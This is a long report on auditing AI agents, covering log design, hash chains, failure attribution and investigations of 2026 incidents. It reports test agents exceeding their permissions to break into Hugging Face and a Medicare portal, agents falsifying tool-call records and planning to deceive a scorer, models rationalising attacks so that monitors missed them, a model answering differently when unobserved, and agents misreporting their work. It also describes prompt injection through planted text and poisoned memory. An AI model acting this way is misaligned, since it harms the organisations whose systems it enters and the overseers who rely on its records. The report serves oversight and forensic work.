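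Measuring coverage also requires knowing how many relevant actions took place, which no one can determine from the log alone. In a test, a developer can have the agent perform a known sequence of actions. After a real incident, an investigator would have to compare the log with independent records, such as those of the mail service.

A larger gap is that the recipient objected to what the email disclosed, but the framework covers only structural rules, which software can check from the fields of a record. Examples are "this tool needs prior approval" and "no network call may follow access to this class of data unless something has cleaned the data first". Nian and colleagues say their framework can't yet decide the rule "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer". The company could partly enforce this rule by labelling confidential database columns and forbidding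 their contents in outgoing email. A person would still have to judge a sentence that identified a customer without copying anything from a labelled column.

### One good record

A good record of the agent's final action, sending the email, might look like the one below. It combines the fields that Nian and colleagues require with a format that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes for agents that work over many steps. The values are invented.

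| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 7F3, step 10 | The action's place in the sequence |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:07 UTC, from the harness's clock | Whether approval came before sending |
| Phase | Sending, second attempt, after a block at step 6 | Whether the action was a retry |
| Tool and arguments | `send_email`, with the recipient, subject and a hash of the text | What the agent asked for |
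| Sources | Draft 2, built partly from the customer query at step 1, labelled "confidential" | Where the content came from |
| Agent | Mail assistant 4.2, with the versions of its model and harness | Which software acted |
| Delegation chain | Employee → mail assistant → email tool → mail service | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Permission mode | `ask`, which the employee selected at 13:40 | Whether the harness should have asked |
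| Approval | Number A-88, from the employee at 14:02:51, for draft 2, used once | Whether anyone approved this exact email |
| Checks | Outgoing-data filter, rules version 9, passed | Which rules the harness applied |
| Result | Accepted by the mail service, with its message number | Whether the action took effect |
| Protection | Previous hash, this entry's hash, signature | Whether anyone changed the entry later |

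Neither proposal lists the permission mode as a separate field, although Shah and Kathrotia's "authorization state" could include it. The mode deserves its own field because it changes the meaning of a missing approval. An email sent without approval is expected behaviour in `automatic` mode, but in `ask` mode it means that the harness failed or something bypassed it. The entry should also identify who or what last changed the mode, since approving a plan can change it without the operator realising.

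The approval entry needs similar detail. Because it refers to draft 2, an auditor can compare the approved text with the text the agent sent. The entry also records how many times the agent has used the approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that an agent that retries a task or resumes after a crash can act on a single approval several times. If the agent sent the same email twice, an entry with only the word "approved" would appear to cover both.

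One entry per action may not be enough. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) recommends writing an entry before each tool call, another after it, and one if the call fails. A harness that writes an entry only once it has the result may have no record of a call that crashes halfway through.

The harness has to write all of these entries, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. It also has to store them where the agent can't change or delete them. A Claude Code agent destroyed a developer's files along with the Git history, so that history would not have met this requirement.

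### Hash chains and signatures

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length. Even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different value. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1), e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the new entry, `h_(i-1)` is the previous hash, and `H` is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) starts its chain with the fixed word "GENESIS".

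Suppose the employee had rejected the email and somebody later changed entry 9 to "approved". An auditor who recalculated the hashes would get a value for `h_9` that didn't match the stored one. If the person who changed the entry had also replaced `h_9`, the mismatch would move to `h_10`, and so on down the chain.

However, anyone can calculate a hash, so a person who controls the whole store can change entry 9 and recalculate every hash after it. They can also delete the last few entries, and the shorter chain will still be valid. Ojewale and colleagues claim that replaying the chain shows whether the log has been truncated, but this works only if the auditor knows from another source what the latest hash should be. A company can solve this by regularly sending its latest hash to an outside party. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system, the Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish such hashes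 on a public ledger.

A digital signature adds a secret key, which the signer uses to sign an entry. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the entry hasn't changed. Someone who gets into the store without the secret key can no longer rewrite entries convincingly. But if the company under investigation holds the key, it can sign a rewritten chain. The people who run the agent should therefore not control the signing key, and an outside party should hold some of the evidence.

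Neither technique proves that an entry was true when the harness wrote it, or that the record is complete. If the harness recorded an approval that nobody gave, the chain would preserve the false entry. An agent might also send a file with a command that the harness doesn't log, and the chain would remain valid without an entry for it. Shah and Kathrotia assume that nobody has tampered with the harness, and they list unlogged routes and attackers who flood the log with events as open problems.

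The log has to be protected from the start of the run. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an existing log protects it only against later changes, and somebody may already have altered it.

An attacker can get false information into an agent's log without tampering with the log, by planting text for the agent to read. In one experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple check of data sources in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers prevented this by matching each result to the tool call that produced it, instead of relying on the source given in the text. Comparing the agent's log with records kept by others also helps. If the mail service lists an email that the agent's log doesn't contain, the log is incomplete, even if its signatures are valid.

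### Current practice and cost

Nian and colleagues draw their evidence about current agents from Agent Audit, a tool that scans source code for security problems. It reported 617 findings in six well-known open-source agent projects, rated 269 of them critical, and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Sixty-four percent involved tools that accept input from the AI model without checking it.

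These numbers do not directly measure auditability. Nian and colleagues reason that a tool with unchecked input can't produce trustworthy records, and that an agent in a project with basic security gaps is unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit. That is plausible, but how secure a tool is doesn't determine how much it logs. The count may also exaggerate the flaws. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings for OpenClaw but classified 615 of them as likely false positives. The proportion could be quite different in the six projects, but the 617 findings are better read as warnings than as confirmed faults.

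The evidence on speed is more direct. Aegis, a program from the same research group, intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It then writes a signed, hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. Since a large language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, few operators would notice the delay. A run with 100 tool calls would take less than a second longer.

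Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a set that its developers chose. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), a count so small that the true rate for similar calls could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

At 1,000 tool calls an hour, even a 1.2% false-alarm rate would produce about 12 false alarms, one operator's entire hourly limit under ISA-18.2. A company can avoid most of them by recording every call but holding only the irreversible ones.

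Writing a record takes very little time. Shah and Kathrotia built software that writes eight types of record. Seven took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds each, and the eighth, for compaction, took 81.6 microseconds. These times exclude any check that requires another AI model, which would take much longer. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 of them would need about half a megabyte.

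Auditors can recover some information even when the logs are missing. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the right key can use these patterns to identify which agent wrote which part of a shared document. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the correct agent. After the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods.

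The method works only if somebody built the patterns in before the agents wrote anything. It identifies only who wrote a text, so it couldn't show who approved an email or which agent deleted a file. Nian and colleagues don't present it as a substitute for logging.

All of this evidence except Shah and Kathrotia's comes from tools that Nian and colleagues developed themselves. They acknowledge this, and that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system with all five conditions measured together. Their results show that a system can keep a detailed, protected record without excessive overhead, but not that an auditor could use one to reach a sound verdict.

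### Three designs compared

Ojewale and colleagues' design follows an AI model from its training data to its release and later use. In one of their examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators need to know which version of the model was answering customers, what instructions it had, and who approved its release. The design therefore gives human decisions their own entries: approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as licensing. Each entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons and any conditions.

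Nian and colleagues object that this design has events for training and deploying a model but none for tool calls, retries or handoffs between agents. The objection is fair, but this longer-term record complements a record of the agent's actions. In the email case, the action record would show what the agent sent, and the longer-term record would show who had allowed that version of the agent to read customer data.

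OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software, defines common names for AI operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, so that one program can read data from several vendors. According to Honeycomb, a monitoring company, Claude Code can already export data in this format, including the conversation, the model and the name of the tool.

The conventions do not require enough evidence for an audit. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two fields in every record of an agent invocation, the type of operation and the AI provider. The agent's version is required only if available, and the messages the model received are optional. A company could therefore follow the conventions fully without keeping the text of the email. Shah and Kathrotia add that the conventions have no labels for how trustworthy or sensitive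 data is, and no count of how often an agent has used an approval. Companies can add such fields themselves, but other companies' software may not be able to interpret them.

The names are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, reports that version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing software not to switch to the newer conventions by default, so one company may have data under both names. An auditor who searches for one name would miss the records that use the other. In May 2026, Greptime described the conventions as still in development, and TrueFoundry, another vendor, says the same of the separate repository that now contains them. Until the names stop changing, each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

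Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to make a record whenever information moves into, out of or between the places where an agent keeps it. These include the model's current context, the run's history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world. Tool calls and compaction are both such movements. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved on average only 17% of the constraints users had set.

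Under this proposal, the harness would list the user's constraints before compaction and record which ones survived. In Summer Yue's case, such a record could have shown when the instruction to wait for her approval disappeared, while a log of tool calls would have shown only the deletions that followed. The harness could also have restored the instruction or stopped the agent.

They compared their records with two simpler kinds in 240 test runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault.

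| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Cause traced to the correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia, without checks by an AI model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia, complete | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The comparison favours their own design because they chose six kinds of fault, including lost constraints and reused approvals, that their records capture and the simpler ones mostly don't. The results show that the additional fields make these faults visible, but not how often they occur in real work.

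When only the links between an agent's inputs and outputs were removed, the records led to the correct step in just 48.3% of faulty runs. When only the approval details and the information needed to check a rollback were removed, the figure was 65.0%. A company that can't adopt the whole design could start with those two groups of fields.

### Identifying agents and their authority

The record needs the versions of the agent's model and harness, because the developer may replace either at any time while keeping the same name, such as "mail assistant". Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which the amount of text processed per solved task varied by up to 40 times between harnesses around the same model. The agent should also have its own account, so that an auditor can distinguish its actions from those of the employee it works for.

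Somebody also has to be answerable for the agent. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national identity system in China that links every agent to a verified legal owner. Owners can be traced without being publicly identified, because the system splits the link between the databases of two public agencies, and anyone seeking an owner's identity must legally compel each agency separately.

Responsibility is harder to trace when several companies are involved. Suppose the employee's agent passes the mailing to a contractor's agent, which picks a third-party skill, a ready-made package of instructions and code. The skill then sends the email through a mail service:

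`employee → company's agent → contractor's agent → skill → mail service`

The company's log records the task the company handed over and the report it got back. The contractor's log records the contractor's agent, the skill and the call to the mail service, but not the employee. An auditor with only the contractor's log can recover three of the five links, so the action doesn't count as fully attributed under Nian and colleagues' measure. They found a similar weakness in Aegis, which reliably captures the component that made the call but not everyone further up the chain.

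The companies could solve part of the problem by passing a shared task number with each handoff and recording which earlier event led to it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies exchange signed pointers, which contain a log entry's location and number and a few non-confidential details. An auditor could then confirm that two companies' entries belong together without reading either company's private data. A pointer doesn't oblige the contractor to keep the full entry or hand it over. The companies' contract needs to require both, because the contractor may have good reason to refuse after an incident.

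The record of each handoff should also state what authority the receiving agent got. Shah and Kathrotia propose checking that the receiving agent's permissions never exceed the delegating agent's. If the company's agent may write only to existing customers, the contractor's agent shouldn't be able to write to anyone else. Other researchers have proposed signed tokens that state what an agent may do and for whom. Nian and colleagues note that these tokens cover the moment of authorisation but not what the agent does afterwards.

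Sometimes there is no single chain to follow, because several agents may contribute to one result or one agent may serve several employees. Nian and colleagues cite research showing that material an agent stored for one user can affect its work for another, even without an attacker. The auditor then needs to know where the content came from as well as who requested the action. Researchers have not yet worked out how several companies could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the complete record.

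### A new store of sensitive data

A complete log creates risks of its own. In the email example, it would contain the customer records, both drafts and the text that the filter blocked, so a log kept to investigate one leak could leak the same information again. Managers could also use the log to monitor employees, since it shows when they worked and what they asked for. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not be used to justify the surveillance of workers.

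The privacy objection applies strongly to putting everything in one log, but much less to recording the permission mode, the approval number and the time. Auditors can use these fields to answer many questions about whether an action was authorized, and the fields contain no customer information. The text of messages and documents can go in a separate encrypted store that few people can open. The main record would then contain only hashes of that text, which auditors could use to detect later changes.

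Ordinary hashes don't hide short or predictable data. Someone could find the phone number behind a hash by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers. Nobody can run this search on a keyed hash without the secret key.

Hashes also limit what an auditor can learn. If the recipient supplies an exact copy of the email, the company can hash it and confirm that the result matches the hash in the record. But if no copy of the text survives, the auditor can't tell from the hash what the email disclosed. The company therefore has to decide in advance which texts it might need, such as messages to people outside the company, and keep those longer than internal drafts.

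Keeping the text separate also makes deletion easier. Removing a customer's details from a hash-chained entry would break the chain. If the entry contains only a hash of the text, the company can delete the text and leave the chain intact. The structured record can then last for years, while most of the text is deleted after a few months. If an agent stores part of a conversation in its long-term memory, however, Shah and Kathrotia want the company to keep that part for as long as the memory exists, so that someone can trace where the memory came from. For an agent to remember a customer's preference for three years, the company would have to keep the supporting transcript that long too, or else delete the memory sooner.

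Audit records are harder to keep for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their observations are screenshots, which can include other people's messages or anything else open at the time. An auditor can't tell from a hash of a screenshot what the agent saw. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots from a run with 1,000 recorded steps would take up hundreds of megabytes or more, compared with half a megabyte for the text records. They suggest storing only the relevant part of each screen or blacking out personal data before storage. Both options save space and protect privacy, but the harness may remove something that later matters.

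Companies should also record who reads the log, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend. An employee who suspected their manager of using the log to monitor them would then have some evidence. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require companies to limit the personal data they hold. They list selective recording, redaction and restricted access as possible answers, but have not established which would leave enough detail for an audit.

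## Reconstructing what an agent did and why

Even when a company has kept a complete and protected record, an investigator has to turn it into an account of what happened. The investigator puts the events in order, links each action to its inputs and the authority for it, looks for the step that determined the outcome, and compares what the agent did with what it was allowed to do.

Suppose the agent that sent the email disclosing customer information had fetched full customer records at step 1, although it needed only order numbers. At step 6, a filter blocked the first draft because it contained an account number. At step 7, the agent removed the number but left in the customer's name and address. The employee approved the new draft at step 9, and the agent sent it at step 10. An investigator can read all of this in the record, but nothing in the record marks one step as the cause of the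 disclosure.

### Order, inputs and authority

Investigators can easily order events when every entry has a time from the same clock, but they often lack such times. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions.

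OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. METR found a way to estimate them and checked its method against the exact times OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls. Estimates like these can show that one phase of an attack followed another, but probably not which of two agents acted first if they acted seconds apart.

The investigator then has to find what each action was based on, which may be something from an earlier run. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which a web agent read a manipulated product page, saved instructions from it to long-term memory and later recalled them on other websites. A trace of the later run would show the agent using a memory, but not the page the memory came from.

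Memories can also lose the limits that came with them. An agent might remember that a manager allows refunds but forget the £50 limit. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, memories lost limits of this kind in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and AI model.

Authority is harder to trace when agents assign work to each other. OpenAI intended to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. An investigator can reconstruct such a delegation chain in full and still find no authorization, because no person had given the coordinating agent the right to assign the work.

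### The decisive step

Failure attribution is the search for the step responsible for an agent's failure. Much current work looks for a decisive error, one whose correction would have turned failure into success. *DeFA* (October 2026) uses an AI model to judge, for each plausible step, whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether the task would have succeeded if the run had continued from the corrected state.

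In DeFA's example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. A second agent compares two rankings from the table at step 16, and the final count appears at step 19. DeFA identifies step 16 as the source of the error, which matches the benchmark's answer. Correcting the count at step 19 would also have fixed the output, but by then the agents were only passing on an earlier mistake.

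Several steps pass the test in the email case. The disclosure would not have happened if the agent had fetched only order numbers at step 1, if it had removed the name and address at step 7, or if the employee had rejected the draft at step 9. DeFA would compare how directly each step explains the failure, which probably favours step 7. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, which points to step 1.

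*DCFA* (2026) defends focusing on one decisive error on the grounds that it shows developers where a repair would be most useful. Someone assigning responsibility needs a longer list of errors. In this case, the agent chose badly twice, whoever configured it gave it more data than it needed, and the employee approved the result.

DeFA's model only estimates what would have happened after a correction. An investigator who still has the AI model can test the estimate by changing the evidence at a chosen point in the run and letting the AI model continue from there. Anthropic did this in September 2026 after its model Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, but this did not meaningfully change the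 model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

One transcript can't show how likely an agent was to act as it did. In another Anthropic incident, a research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped partly by luck and not only because of the realisation.

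These experiments are possible only if the company preserves the model as well as its logs. METR could not question the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it removed a source of evidence. Companies could meet both needs by giving investigators supervised access to an isolated copy.

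### What the agent was allowed to do

Failure attribution starts from a task that failed, but an agent can complete its task and still break the rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which agents often produced the correct result but also took an unauthorised action. If the email agent had written a perfect report and copied the customer records elsewhere, a tool that only traces the causes of failed tasks would have missed the copying.

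Checking an agent's actions against rules also requires information that ordinary logs often lack. In another cited study, researchers ran existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times, so for rules that depended on earlier events, the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

The investigator also needs to know how each rule was supposed to take effect. Developers often write security rules in files that the agent reads at the start of a run. Shah and Kathrotia report that 84% to 96% of the security rules in one collection of such files had no matching control in the harness. A rule in a file therefore shows what the developer wanted, and perhaps what the agent had read, but not that anything would have blocked a violation.

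Incomplete or inaccurate instructions make it harder to tell when an agent broke them. OpenAI told its agents to use only one specified weakness in their assigned target, so METR could easily establish that they had gone beyond the task. Anthropic, however, did not specify which systems its models could attack, and it told them they had no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error. Even so, no test prompt could authorise access to the other organisations' computers.

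### How accurately AI models read traces

Researchers test failure attribution methods on collections of failed runs in which the responsible step is already labelled. On Who&When, one of the first of these collections, from 2025, the best of three early methods found the right step in only 14.2% of cases. AI models also did poorly at locating errors in TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark.

Newer methods follow how information passes from step to step instead of judging each step separately. *FALAT* (2026) searches these connections and then checks the steps around its first answer. In tests on Who&When with three different AI models, it found the responsible agent and the decisive step more accurately than two specialised methods. It also did better than simply asking an AI model.

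Newer methods improve on the early ones but aren't reliable enough to settle an investigation. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) warns that AI judges can be unreliable over long runs. DCFA finds that existing methods often give shallow explanations and get worse as traces grow longer. Both papers propose alternatives, so they may overstate the weaknesses of earlier work, but the difficulty with long traces matters because those are the ones people most need help with.

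Agent accuracy measures only how often the method names the right agent, while step accuracy measures how often it names the exact step. If one agent takes 60 of the 100 steps in a run, correctly naming that agent still leaves 60 steps to check.

The test sets are also small. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) used a set of 184 runs, so an advantage of five percentage points is only about nine runs. All 184 had failed, so the test didn't measure whether a method could tell a failed run from a successful one. The labels are uncertain too, because choosing the decisive step can require considerable expertise and people may disagree.

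Keeping better records of what an agent did may help more than finding better readers for them. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, detailed records showed causes that simpler logs did not, but they had designed the records to capture those kinds of fault.

When METR investigated a real incident, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices. It gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

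Some of the agents' analysis was wrong. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and METR did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocuous description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

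METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have read everything in six days. It noticed no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out. A second reading by a different company's model would reduce that risk. Investigators would still need to open the cited entries themselves, which METR found difficult because single messages made little sense out of context.

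### How people read traces

People have trouble with much smaller traces. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews several studies of how people read them. In one, four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced. In another, 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb to check agents' work, not full reviews. In a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer, the method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

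Designers have built interfaces that summarise long runs, but it is hard to measure whether they help investigators. *AgentGUI* (2026) compared its display with an existing dashboard that contained the same kinds of information. Eight participants each examined two runs, one in each interface, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. Because participants were given the questions, the study didn't test whether they would notice a violation that nobody had asked about.

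*Atlas* (2026) used broader questions in a study of reviews of 28 long research runs, half with only a chat interface and half with a visual summary as well. Participants rated whether they could tell which choices the agent had made, why it had made them, and which directions it had considered but not pursued, all of which an investigator would want to know. However, these ratings measure how well people think they understand a run. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, a better interface made people more confident without making them much more accurate. A stronger test would be to plant known violations in long runs and count how many of them reviewers find.

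### Records, reports and reasoning

An investigator may have three kinds of evidence about an agent's run, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

| Evidence | Example | What it can help establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside record of actions | A mail service's log of a sent email | What took effect, and when | It may be incomplete or altered |
| The agent's own report | A summary at the end of a task | What the agent told its user | The model composes it afterwards, and it may be false |
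| The agent's written reasoning | Text the model writes before a tool call | What the model considered, at least on paper | It may omit or rationalise the real basis for an action |

Outside records are usually the best place to start because the model doesn't write them. They also let an investigator check how complete other evidence is. METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one, and estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

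An agent with enough access can tamper with the record of its actions. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, that agents had made a tool call look different from what actually ran. All the cases it found were small tests and obvious to a reader. METR could not rule out subtler changes, because successful tampering might leave no evidence.

OpenAI gives a different account in its technical report on the incident, saying that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be true if they concern different logs, but METR believed that an automated grader would probably have used transcripts like the ones METR examined. An independent record of the commands, kept where the agents could not reach it, would best resolve the disagreement.

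The agent's own report is the weakest of the three on questions of fact. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly said that a rollback could not restore a database. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily produce a better answer. Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic questioned it about the risk of real harm, and it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. An investigator can still use the agent's report to decide what to check in the records, such as whether a backup exists.

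Written reasoning is harder to assess. It comes before the action, so it can't be a response to an investigator's questions, and it can be candid. Many of OpenAI's agents wanted to falsify the record of their tool calls, but METR found that they showed little interest in changing their written reasoning. Some wrote openly in it about deceiving the automated scorer, which exposed what they were trying to hide in the tool record.

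Anthropic learned that a model's written reasoning can mislead investigators. In July 2026, it said, based on what its models had written, that they had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. When Anthropic showed other copies of Claude Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

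The same reasoning from Claude Mythos 5 also misled new automated monitors that Anthropic tested, which examine an agent's reasoning after a run. The monitors concluded that no real harm was occurring and missed the incident, though they caught the others. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

The agent's reasoning is therefore useful mainly as a source of explanations to test. A statement that counts against the agent, such as a plan to deceive a scorer, probably deserves more weight than one that excuses it. The investigator still has to compare either statement with the agent's actions and, where possible, rerun the model under changed conditions.

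### How long discovery took

In the four 2026 cases below, developers had records of what their agents were doing but took days to months to find the harm or connect it to their agents.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it or made the link | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 8 weeks |
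| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months |

These are the dates when the developer discovered the incidents. The organisations whose systems the agents entered may have noticed sooner, as Hugging Face did, or not at all.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

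After a second alert on 5 July, responders this time took a compromised internal service offline and preserved its storage. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It had people reading its alerts, so the failure was in how they interpreted the alerts and whom they told.

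Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity inside its own systems. The following day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service.

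When OpenAI passed this on, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies found the connection by comparing details from their separate investigations. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July.

Hugging Face could reconstruct much of the attack without OpenAI's transcripts. It had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used, according to a passage from its account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also ran AI analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events. A later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging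 Face*, grouped about 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters.

Those logs showed what the agents had done to Hugging Face, but METR needed the message board and the transcripts to learn how hundreds of them came to take part. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was poorly suited to estimating what share of agents joined the attack, because it left out many that didn't. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything. METR found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

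Outside records also helped explain why the agents used the board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among these 198. This supports the explanation that agents turned to the board when they could not complete their tasks, without relying on what the agents wrote about their motives.

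METR's access was unusually good for an outside investigator, but OpenAI chose the dates to examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR also said that wanting to keep companies willing to share information had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

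### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own account. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, during a review of earlier training and tests prompted by the Hugging Face incident. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

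About eight weeks of that delay came before OpenAI discovered the activity, and nearly four came afterwards. The second part is easier to shorten, because it depended on when OpenAI chose to tell the agencies. OpenAI said it had planned to finish investigating before sending them a full account, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

The notice went by email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, and the agency reported the incident to Australia's cybersecurity authorities on 15 September. Companies and government agencies could avoid some of this delay by agreeing on a monitored contact point in advance.

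The Australian government did not detect the access either. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the government's investigation will examine why. They also quote OpenAI's statement that its review "found no evidence of patient records being accessed". Australia's defence minister said that the portal held aggregated data, not individual medical histories, which makes that finding more credible. Without such supporting information, a finding of no evidence is only as reliable as the logs and the way they were searched.

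### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched its own test runs for incidents. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's models might have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

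The speed of that search shows the evidence had been available for months. Anthropic said real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped it find the problem sooner, and that both it and the outside company that built the tests could have reviewed their logs or transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

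The first search also missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in its own files in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so the company's published count of three was incomplete. Before reporting a count, an investigator needs a separate way to check that the search covered all the relevant runs, such as a list of every test from the system that launched them.

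Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or greater severity. Reviewing the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work.

The first scan could miss an incident that left none of the signs it searched for, and Claude could misjudge an incident it read. Anthropic also used its own model to look for misconduct by its own models. The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if someone outside the search team had hidden additional test cases among the transcripts.

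METR is to follow with an outside investigation of the four incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. In the Hugging Face case, METR had six days on site and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, or about $300 per transcript examined.

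## Duties for AI agents in law, standards and official guidance

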